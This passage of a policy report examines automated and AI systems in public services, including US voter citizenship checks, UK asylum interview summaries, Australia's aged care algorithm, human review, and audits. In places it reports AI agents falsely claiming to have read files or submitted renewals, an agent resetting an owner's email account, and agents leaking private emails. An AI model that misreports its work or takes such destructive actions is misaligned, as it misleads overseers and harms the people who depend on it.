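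Texas flagged 2,724 people, sent their names to the counties, and told the counties to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who did not respond within 30 days. When counties found that some were citizens, a state spokeswoman told The Texas Tribune that the process was "working exactly as it should". In September 2026 the state confirmed that at least 578 of the 2,724 (21 percent) were citizens, and told counties to reinstate those they had wrongly removed (Hutzler 2026, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*).

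Such errors are also hard to count because the affected person must correct them. In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 people. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and the county found that another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not. Nobody had established the status of the other 58. SAVE's error rate among the people it flagged was therefore between 14 percent, if all 58 were noncitizens, and 83 percent, if all were citizens. The county's elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but feared that some were eligible.

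Texas could have done much of this work itself, because its driver's licence agency already held proof of citizenship for some flagged voters, including 11 of the 97 in Travis County. The state neither checked with the agency nor told counties to. A DHS official said it was up to the states to decide what to do with SAVE's results, while Texas said its secretary of state's office was not an investigative agency. Many counties then wrote to the voters, who had the least information about why SAVE had flagged them.

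SAVE looks far more accurate when its errors are measured against all the voters it checked rather than only those it flagged. By September it had checked more than 65 million voters nationwide and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In December, News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported on an examination of the program in which 22 percent of flagged people were citizens. If that rate held for all 28,635, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or about 0.01 percent of the voters it checked.

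The official accuracy rate measures how often staff verify records correctly in manual reviews, not how many flags are right. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this rate was 98 percent last year and that DHS lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent.

A wrongly flagged voter remains a citizen, and a county can restore the voter's registration, though not a vote missed in a past election. But DHS also receives referrals of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, because falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime.

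A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law, but the Supreme Court revived it in September while the case continues. Federal law bars systematic removals from voter rolls within 90 days of a federal election, though the court noted that individual checks remain legal then. In October, North Carolina began writing to more than 1,000 flagged voters. *North Carolina sends vague letter to voters flagged by citizenship database* (Knutson and Rice, 2026) reports that the state says replying is voluntary.

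### Asylum interviews summarised by a language model

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses language models in asylum cases. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Another answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital-rights group Open Rights Group, reports that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. These tools support caseworkers' decisions and are not AI agents.

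In a 2024 pilot, caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than those without. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found no difference in quality in a sample of decisions. But specialists had read every summary in advance and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one. Even after this check, 23 percent of the 26 users who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries.

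The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026, and specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. Of the 203 they examined between April and July, 45 (22 percent) failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15 percent of the original 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the specialists may have applied different standards.

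These checks may miss the most damaging errors. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's rule that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but it cannot fail for a low score on that measure. Applicants are the most likely to notice an omission. They may correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI in their case.

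Caseworkers have not filled this gap. The inbox where they can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months, while specialists who reviewed 203 summaries failed at least 30 of them. Open Rights Group estimates that those 203 were about 0.3 percent of the total, assuming one summary for each of roughly 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not published the actual total, so the share could be higher.

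The department replies that people make the decisions. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so the summary must be replacing some of that reading. The objection is partly right. A caseworker who conducted the interview may need only a reminder, and 73 percent of those surveyed in 2025 said their unit always or often had the same person interview and decide. But the summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which makes them a poor guide for a caseworker new to the case. Such caseworkers are common, since 42 percent of caseworkers left in the year to May 2025.

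Those figures come from the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. *An inspection of asylum casework* also describes how the Home Office performed before the summaries were introduced. Inspectors rated only 54 percent of sampled decisions satisfactory, while the Home Office rated 62 percent satisfactory. Most of the others still reached the correct outcome, but 6 percent of all sampled decisions were wrong. Errors can also favour applicants. An internal review of 47 decisions to grant asylum found that 37 lacked enough evidence. Inspectors also found that some staff had broken the rules by using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Since changing computer systems, the department had been unable to tell its decision-making units the results of appeals against their decisions, so the units could not learn from them.

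Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. The chief inspector has asked the group for more information but has not said whether an inspection will follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

### How a missing date could decide a case

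The following case is hypothetical. Mr Haile, who has no lawyer, claims asylum in the UK.

1. **Interview.** Asked when the police arrested him, Mr Haile answers "in the spring", and the interviewer notes that he is vague. Forty questions later, he remembers that it was 6 May, two days after his daughter's birthday. The transcript contains both answers.
2. **Summary.** The language model includes the arrest and the first answer but leaves out the date.
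3. **Decision.** The interviewer has since left. A new caseworker reads the note and the summary but only skims the transcript. She writes that Mr Haile could not say when the police arrested him, which damages his credibility. She gives little weight to a hospital letter of 9 May about his injuries, because she has no date to connect it with.
4. **Appeal.** Mr Haile does not know that the summary exists. He assumes that the Home Office rejects his whole story, so he argues about the danger at home and never mentions the date. The tribunal has the transcript, but nobody points the judge to the later answer, and the judge accepts the caseworker's finding.
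5. **Further appeal.** The next court considers only errors of law. It sees a finding that Mr Haile is not credible, and has no reason to reread the interview.

Mr Haile's right to correct the interview record would not have helped, because the record was accurate. Checking that record at the third step could have stopped the error with the least harm to him. If the Home Office had required caseworkers to cite the transcript for every finding against an applicant, his caseworker would have had to search for his answers about the arrest before writing her letter. A lawyer or judge who read the whole interview could still have found the date at the fourth step, but by then Mr Haile would have spent months as a refused asylum seeker.

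### Confirmed uses and reported plans

Immigration authorities also use language models. The DHS inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists a tool from the software company Palantir that summarises and translates tips from the public for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The inventory confirms that ICE uses the tool but does not show how accurate it is. A mistranslated tip could direct officers to the wrong person, who would have no reason to suspect a translation error.

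The evidence on visas is weaker. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was starting an AI-assisted review of student visa holders' social media accounts to find people it considered supporters of Hamas. The report relied on officials' descriptions, which did not make clear whether a language model read the posts.

In Britain, the Home Office has told Parliament that it does not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews, according to Parallel Parliament. Other uses are harder to rule out. Open Rights Group complains in *New report* that officials routinely cite national security when they withhold or redact information about AI at the border.

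### When applicants use AI

Applicants and their lawyers use language models too, and the applicant bears the consequences of any mistakes. In 2025 a judge in the UK's Upper Tribunal found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had relied on AI research without checking it. Some of the cases he cited did not exist, and others did not support his argument. An applicant working alone may not know that a model can invent citations, which a lawyer could check in a legal database.

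Translation errors can do more damage because they change the applicant's own evidence. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on an Afghan woman who told US officials she had gone through a particular event alone. An automated translation of her written statement changed "I" to "we", and the court rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. The tool was older than today's language models, which probably translate better. But an applicant who can't read English still has no way to check the statement she signs.

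An AI agent that handles filings could also miss a deadline. The US generally requires people to apply for asylum within a year of arriving. If an agent falsely reported that it had filed the application, its user might not find out until the year had ended. This is an inference, not a documented case. In Britain, the Home Office can treat a claim as withdrawn if an applicant misses an interview or loses contact. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* counts 12,843 claims withdrawn by the Home Office rather than the applicant, and notes that two parliamentary committees have raised concerns about wrongful withdrawals.

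The evidence that AI helps people who can't get a lawyer is mostly indirect. In a field study by Chien and Kim (2024), 91 American legal aid workers received paid AI tools, and about nine in ten said the tools made them more productive. More productive staff could take on more clients, but the study covered legal aid in general and relied on the workers' own estimates.

Language models may be most useful to an unrepresented applicant for work he can check himself. Mr Haile could give a chatbot his refusal letter and interview transcript and ask, in his own language, where the two differ. If it pointed him to the answer about 6 May, he could find that line in the transcript and send it to the tribunal. He could do this without trusting the chatbot's knowledge of the law, but he would need the transcript and would have to ask before his 14 days ran out.

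## Human review: when a person can stop an error

The caseworker who refused Mr Haile's asylum claim had the full transcript and could have rejected the summary, but she still missed the date. Agencies and vendors in all five fields answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. That is often true, but it does not show that the person could have noticed a mistake or done anything about it.

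In human review, a person examines a system's output and can change it before it takes effect. An override is the reviewer's power to replace the output with their own decision.

### Five conditions for a useful reviewer

A reviewer can reliably stop an error only if they:

1. see the evidence, and not just the system's output
2. have time to check it
3. know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong answer
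4. may override the output
5. suffer no penalty for doing so.

An organization that deploys an agent can test each of these five conditions separately. If each held in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 percent of cases (0.9 to the fifth power).

Reviewers are much better able to catch an error when they have independent evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a predictive model scores reports of child abuse and neglect, and call screeners decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the model to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had details from the caller and could look up the family's records. Someone who sees only an AI agent's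 summary has nothing to check it against. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often falsely claimed to have read every file, so a reviewer needs the original documents and a log of what the agent opened.

Review time is the easiest condition to check. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Rule-based software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file. An office that gives one reviewer 200 cases in a seven-hour day allows about two minutes for each, even if its policy requires careful review.

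Reviewers also need to know what a correct answer looks like and be told to check for it. Veterans Affairs gave its reviewers a weaker checklist for automated claims, so even an expert who followed it would have approved defective letters.

A formal power to override an automated system may have little effect. Polish job centres used a rule-based system from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. In the United States, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length its algorithm predicted, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed that target risked lower performance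 ratings.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how a language model's suggestions affect people who know the field. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average. They advise people on SNAP and other programmes but don't decide claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability. The researchers based the questions on common SNAP errors, and two specialists confirmed each answer.

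A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help and got 49 percent right, compared with 20 to 25 percent for guessing. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance to control how often the chatbot was right.

| How often the chatbot was right | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% | |
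| 53–73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | 27 points |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But the gains levelled off as the chatbots improved, and the best ones added only three points more than the middling ones. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, because they often rejected its advice. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau".

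The caseworkers also accepted bad advice. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly 38 percent of the time with no suggestion, 73 percent with a correct one and about 18 percent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy from 75 percent to about 30 percent. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

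Both problems seem to come from caseworkers' habit of following the chatbot without regard to its quality. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and this rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22 percent alone, 68 percent with a correct suggestion and 13 percent with a wrong one. By a rough calculation, a chatbot would raise their average if it was right more than about one time in six. On easy questions, where they already scored 75 percent alone, it would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time to avoid lowering their average. Nava, a company that built a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, took part in the research. Its chatbot got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76 percent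 of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words. It probably does better than that on easy questions, but it may be only slightly above the 80 percent needed there.

The experiment therefore supports giving staff a chatbot for rules they seldom use. It is also evidence against relying on the same staff to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion reached the right answer less than a fifth of the time, whereas the earlier example of 200,000 renewals was based on people catching 70 percent of errors in time.

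Caseworkers might do better in a real office, because the researchers asked them not to use manuals or search engines and chose unusually difficult questions. They might also do worse. More than a third of the participants failed a test of careful reading, and office staff have interruptions and deadlines too. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so it saved no noticeable time.

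Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check it, but they have not yet shown that this improves accuracy. They are less hopeful about warning labels, which can also make people distrust correct advice. For questions that determine a client's eligibility, they say caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all.

### Following a biased recommendation

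Hiring experiments show the same deference. In 2025 Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations that appeared to come from a language model. The applicants included equally qualified white and non-white men. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose the two groups at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90 percent of the time.

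Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations made choices that were 13 percent less biased. That is a useful reduction for a simple measure, but most of the bias remained. The applicants were invented and the participants had no vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

If recruiters do behave this way, they offer limited protection to an applicant whom the same model rejects at many employers. Suppose one model wrongly rejects an applicant at ten companies, and each company's recruiter has an independent 10 percent chance of reversing the rejection. The chance that all ten still reject her is 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). Without recruiters, that chance would be 100 percent, so their review helps, but much less than ten independent decisions would.

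### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can request approval dozens of times during one task. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. A reviewer who approves nearly every request can easily stop reading them. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most of the requests may be harmless.

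An earlier Anthropic analysis, from February, suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This can work for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it fails. A benefits worker can't test a renewal this way and may discover an error weeks later, when a claimant's payment doesn't arrive.

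Approval also does little good if the reviewer doesn't know what they are approving. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash asked before it reset its owner's email account. A researcher who was not the owner confirmed twice, but neither confirmation prevented the damage.

### The aged care tool that staff cannot overrule

In these experiments, people could reject a system's advice but often followed it when it was wrong. Many aged care assessors in Australia do disagree with the system they use, but the law forbids them to change its answer.

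Support at Home is a national programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy to help older people stay in their homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor may also use some of 11 clinical tests, for example of memory or mobility. One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another rates how urgently the person needs help. The system is rule-based and uses no language model. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the classification as a "rules-based algorithm". The health department insists that it is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site.

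Assessors can also type in their observations, but the algorithm ignores them, so they have no effect on how much support the government will fund. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing in April 2026, reports that officials called these notes very important for planning a person's support.

Assessors could override the tool during its first trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. The government decided to remove this power while preparing its 2024–25 budget, but a May 2025 guide still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. Assessors lost this power on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect.

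The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, include talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the change. The new manual still allowed overrides for short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and for moves into residential care. But it no longer allowed assessors to move anyone from one ongoing level of home support to another.

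The same papers show that in 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry based its opinion partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and it expressly did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without one. *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, published by BD Times, reports that no outside expert audited the tool's actual results. The department therefore tested the questions on a large scale, but not the system it later used, in which nobody can correct the answer.

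Officials defended the change by arguing that the old system was unfair because it depended too much on the assessor. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20 to 25 percent of packages were approved at the highest level, but in some areas the share was as high as 60 percent. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

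The regional differences are stronger evidence than the unspent money, though some areas may have had frailer applicants. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* describes the unspent money as wrongly allocated, but people may also leave funds unspent because they can't find a care worker.

Assessors complained that the change reduced them to data entry. Senator David Pocock asked officials what an assessor was for if the tool's answer was final. Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This check lets assessors correct inaccurate information, but not a rule that gives the wrong result from accurate information, which was the fault behind Robodebt.

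Motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months, is the clearest example. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the tool's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with the disease needed help. Assessors who had met a patient could see the urgency but could not change the result. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with the disease. This fixed one systematic error, but assessors still cannot correct the results if they find another.

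Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, also published the argument that errors compound across the 11 clinical tests. If each test were right 95 percent of the time, all 11 would be right in only 57 percent of assessments. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because assessors use only the tests a person needs, and a small error in one may not change the funding level. The possibility of compounding errors is still a reason to let someone compare the result with the person in front of them.

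People requested 989 reviews between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. The department had finished 606 of the 989. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 percent of those 224 decisions. It found that another 102 requests had no legal standing, and applicants withdrew 215. Liao does not account for the other 65.

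As with the reversed denials at UnitedHealth, this figure is not the error rate for all decisions, because few people ask for a review. If assessments continued at the previous year's rate of about 200,000, fewer than 1 in 100 led to a request for review.

In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan compared the aged care reforms to Robodebt, asking in Parliament whether they were "robo aged care" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the automated assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

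The conservative opposition, the Greens and Pocock then sponsored a bill to bring back the override. It would also require decision letters to explain how the department had used the tool, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a backdated reassessment. The Senate had passed the bill by early July despite opposition from the governing Labor party, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The bill also needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

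The government offered narrower remedies. It announced an escalation route for complex cases where the result doesn't seem to match a person's needs, and it let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts dismissed the editing change as a "workaround", because assessors can change the answers but the algorithm still sets the level of support.

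EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of 26 October, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not explained to the public how answers lead to results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, one on transparency and one on independent monitoring of automated decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing staff to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Ombudsman did not test how often the tool is wrong, so the case for an override rests on the lack of any safeguard.

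The department only "noted" the recommendation. In late November a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for premature admissions to hospitals and care homes.

As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change the funding level the tool sets. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It also expects an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year. The department published information about the classification algorithm in October, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

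### The case against overrides

Consistency is a serious argument against letting assessors override a tool, because overrides used badly can create more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a tool gives 500 out of 10,000 people too little funding and classifies everyone else correctly. Assessors who can override it notice 300 of the 500 and raise their funding, but they also raise funding for 4 percent of the other 9,500, or 380 people, who did not need it. Wrong decisions rise from 500 to 580.

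Whether this is worse depends on who bears the errors. The number of people with too little support falls from 500 to 200, but the budget has to cover the extra 380 packages. The department says that funds for aged care are limited, so other people may wait longer. Anyone who argues for overrides has to accept the extra spending and possible delays or explain how to limit them.

Overrides can also bring back bias. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk on a points-based score, but judges could override that default. The economist Alex Albright (2019) found that they did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The judges' discretion therefore added a racial gap to any bias already in the score.

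Another objection is that human review can protect the deploying body more than the affected person. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The experiments with caseworkers and job applicants support this conclusion. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems look safe. A tired reviewer with two minutes per case will add little accuracy but can be blamed for the decision because they signed it. Legal responsibility is covered under who answers for the harm.

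These objections are better reasons to control overrides than to forbid them. An office can require a written reason and have a second person check any override that leaves the affected person worse off. It can also compare how often different assessors override the tool, and for whom. If one assessor raises the tool's result for 30 percent of clients and colleagues with similar clients do so for 5 percent, a manager can look at the files. As Aged Care Insite describes it, the Australian bill already limits overrides to one direction, since assessors could use them when the tool had underestimated someone's needs.

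A ban on overrides may not even produce consistency, because staff who can't change a result may change the answers that lead to it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which child welfare workers did this to get around faulty algorithms. An Australian assessor who thinks a client needs level 4, but sees the form return level 3, can now reopen it and might be tempted to record a worse fall or a poorer memory. That client would get the right help through a false record, while a client with the same needs and a more scrupulous assessor would stay at level 3. Letting assessors override the result openly, with a written reason, would also show the department where its rules fail, which altered answers would hide.

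### Which decisions to check one by one

Checking every case makes most sense for decisions that take something away, are hard to reverse, and are few enough for someone to read the evidence properly. Examples include refusing asylum, ending a disabled person's benefits and denying urgent treatment. CMS requires clinicians to review every denial in WISeR. Reviewers should ideally form a view before seeing the system's answer, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles did worst when a wrong suggestion replaced something they already knew. In a 2021 experiment on decisions about food and nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so an office would have to require them.

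Human review works poorly for long runs of routine cases. If an agent copies addresses correctly 499 times out of 500 and a clerk checks 50 a day, the clerk will see one error every two weeks on average. Few people stay alert for that long. The office could test the clerk by adding cases with known errors to the queue and removing them before they take effect. If the clerk misses most of them, the money for this review would be better spent on software that compares each address with the original document.

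When an agent takes many small actions, one well-informed approval is worth more than thirty quick ones. The agent could work freely on a draft, then stop for approval before it submits a form, pays money, deletes a record or sends private data to someone new. The approval request should describe the consequence of the action. "This will erase all the email stored on this computer" would have given Ash's researcher more to consider than a proposal to reset the account.

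If an office lets a language model handle simple cases and pass difficult ones to staff, the model may miss some of the difficult ones. Moon and colleagues worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to test whether language tools, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, could follow families' progress in caseworkers' notes. The tools could help show whether a family was meeting the goals in its plan, but they failed to detect cases that called for a social worker's discretion, which were the ones where staff most wanted help. Newer models may do better than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, but an office that relies on a model to choose cases for review should also check some of those it did not choose.

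Some errors never reach a reviewer. The voucher holder left the landlord's chat without applying, so staff had no application to examine. Ms Smith's agent reported a renewal that the state never received, and her Medicaid would still have closed on 31 March even if the state had employed excellent reviewers with plenty of time and full power to override.

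## Audits, stop rules, appeals and repair

The state could have noticed Ms Smith's missing renewal without anyone reviewing her case. It only had to compare the list of people due to renew in March with the renewals it had received, and ask anyone whose renewal was missing whether they had tried to send a form. Checks like this across many cases are part of containment. Containment begins before an agent handles its first real case and ends when the office has put things right for everyone an error has harmed.

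### Permissions and logs

The simplest protection is to make the most harmful actions impossible. A renewal agent has to read the file of the person whose case it is handling, ask for missing documents and draft an update. It doesn't have to open other people's files, close a case or change the bank account that receives the payments. The office should build these limits into its database and payment system, because a model may not follow a written instruction. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents with broad access disclosed private emails in response to ordinary-looking requests.

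Permissions can also limit how many cases an agent handles. Suppose an agent handles 1,500 cases a day, a fault affects 1 percent of them, and the office takes 20 working days to notice. The fault would affect 300 people. A cap of 75 cases a day would reduce that to 15.

The office also needs a log that the agent cannot edit. For each case, it should record which version of the model and its instructions was running, which documents the agent opened, what it changed, and whether the receiving system confirmed the change. Smyth and colleagues could show that agents had falsely claimed complete reviews only because they had such a record. The log contains a lot of private information, so the office has to restrict who can read it.

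### A trial that affects nobody

The office can then run the system on past cases without letting its output reach anyone. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, did this with Colorado's unemployment office and the US Department of Labor. They worked in a sealed test environment on the state's secure system.

When someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator has to decide whether the reason for leaving qualifies. The adjudicator often needs to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The Colorado tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. It was a decision-support tool, not an agent. To keep claimants' data inside the state's system, it used small versions of Meta's Llama 3, which are now outdated.

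Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four of them, two using the tool and two working without it, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The controlled comparison found no overall benefit from the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could be chance, and reviewers rated the drafts written with it about the same as those written without it. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and editing took up the time that drafting had saved. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and in 90 comparisons the reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the office had sent in the past, by 54 percent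 to 31 percent. An agency that relied on either of those results might well have bought the tool.

The adjudicators' unaided questions in the trial were also better than the historical ones, by 56 percent to 26 percent. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or they may have done better because they had no backlog and knew that someone would check their work. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted this improvement as an effect of the tool.

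The tool may still help some staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. They wrote better questions with it and caught up with their colleagues. Two people are too few to establish that the tool helps, but the result is a good reason to test it on new staff. The trial measured the quality of questions, not decisions, so it cannot show whether more claimants would have received the right decision. Magesh and colleagues conclude that a sandbox cannot fully predict how a tool will perform in a working office, and recommend introducing such tools gradually.

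### Release in stages

A fault in 1 percent of cases affects about five people if the office starts with 500 renewals, 50 if it starts with 5,000, and 2,000 if it starts with all 200,000. The office should choose the first cases at random, since an agent that handles only easy renewals will look better than it is. The office also has to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

California's unemployment office shows what can happen without this step. During the pandemic, it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a fraud detection system had flagged, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate, according to Ho and colleagues. The system used an algorithm to score claims, not a language model. If the office had first investigated 50 flagged claims at random, it would have expected to find about 27 legitimate ones.

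A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage. US federal purchasing guidance from 2025 encourages agencies to make suppliers restore the previous version if a new one does not meet the required standard.

### Independent checks of results

The team that runs an agent and the company that sells it have an incentive to believe that it works, so someone else should check what happened to the people it served. Ho and colleagues call their case for such checks "evaluation as due process". Under the US Constitution, the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's benefits. To judge fairness, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the cost of extra safeguards. An agency that has never measured how often its system is wrong cannot know the risk of a wrong decision, so Ho and colleagues argue that measuring it is part of a fair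 procedure. They accept that no existing law states this duty explicitly.

Their own audit needed little more than a web browser. They found unemployment chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions. Only 14 chatbots gave useful help on how to file a claim, eight helped with which documents to provide, and six helped with whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Georgia had said its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions.

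The five chatbots that appeared to use generative AI did better. Mississippi's and Indiana's each answered 10 of 11 harder questions correctly, although South Dakota's answered only three. Many of the mistakes involved sums and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly explained that a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those of their best quarter. It then said that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when $4,500 would have been enough. A satisfaction survey would probably miss such an error, because the claimant doesn't know the right answer.

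Government auditors found that 38 percent of the answers the IRS, the federal tax agency, gave by telephone in 1987 were wrong or incomplete. The agency began its own programme of test calls the following year. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, but callers were waiting longer and fewer were getting through, which an audit of accuracy alone would not have shown.

Most state call centres have never measured their own accuracy, so it may seem unfair to demand tests of AI, and an agency might keep a bad manual system just to avoid them. To address this objection, Ho and colleagues would match the testing effort to the risk, exempt small pilots with good safeguards from the full requirements, and let agencies measure staff and AI at the same time. Agencies need that comparison anyway, because an 8 percent error rate could be a reason to drop an agent or to expand its use, depending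 on how often staff get the same cases wrong.

Auditors should sample cases from everyone who was due to renew, not only from the renewals the agent reported as complete. Checking reported renewals against the state's records can reveal false completion reports, but it will miss people whose cases the agent never opened.

### How many cases to check

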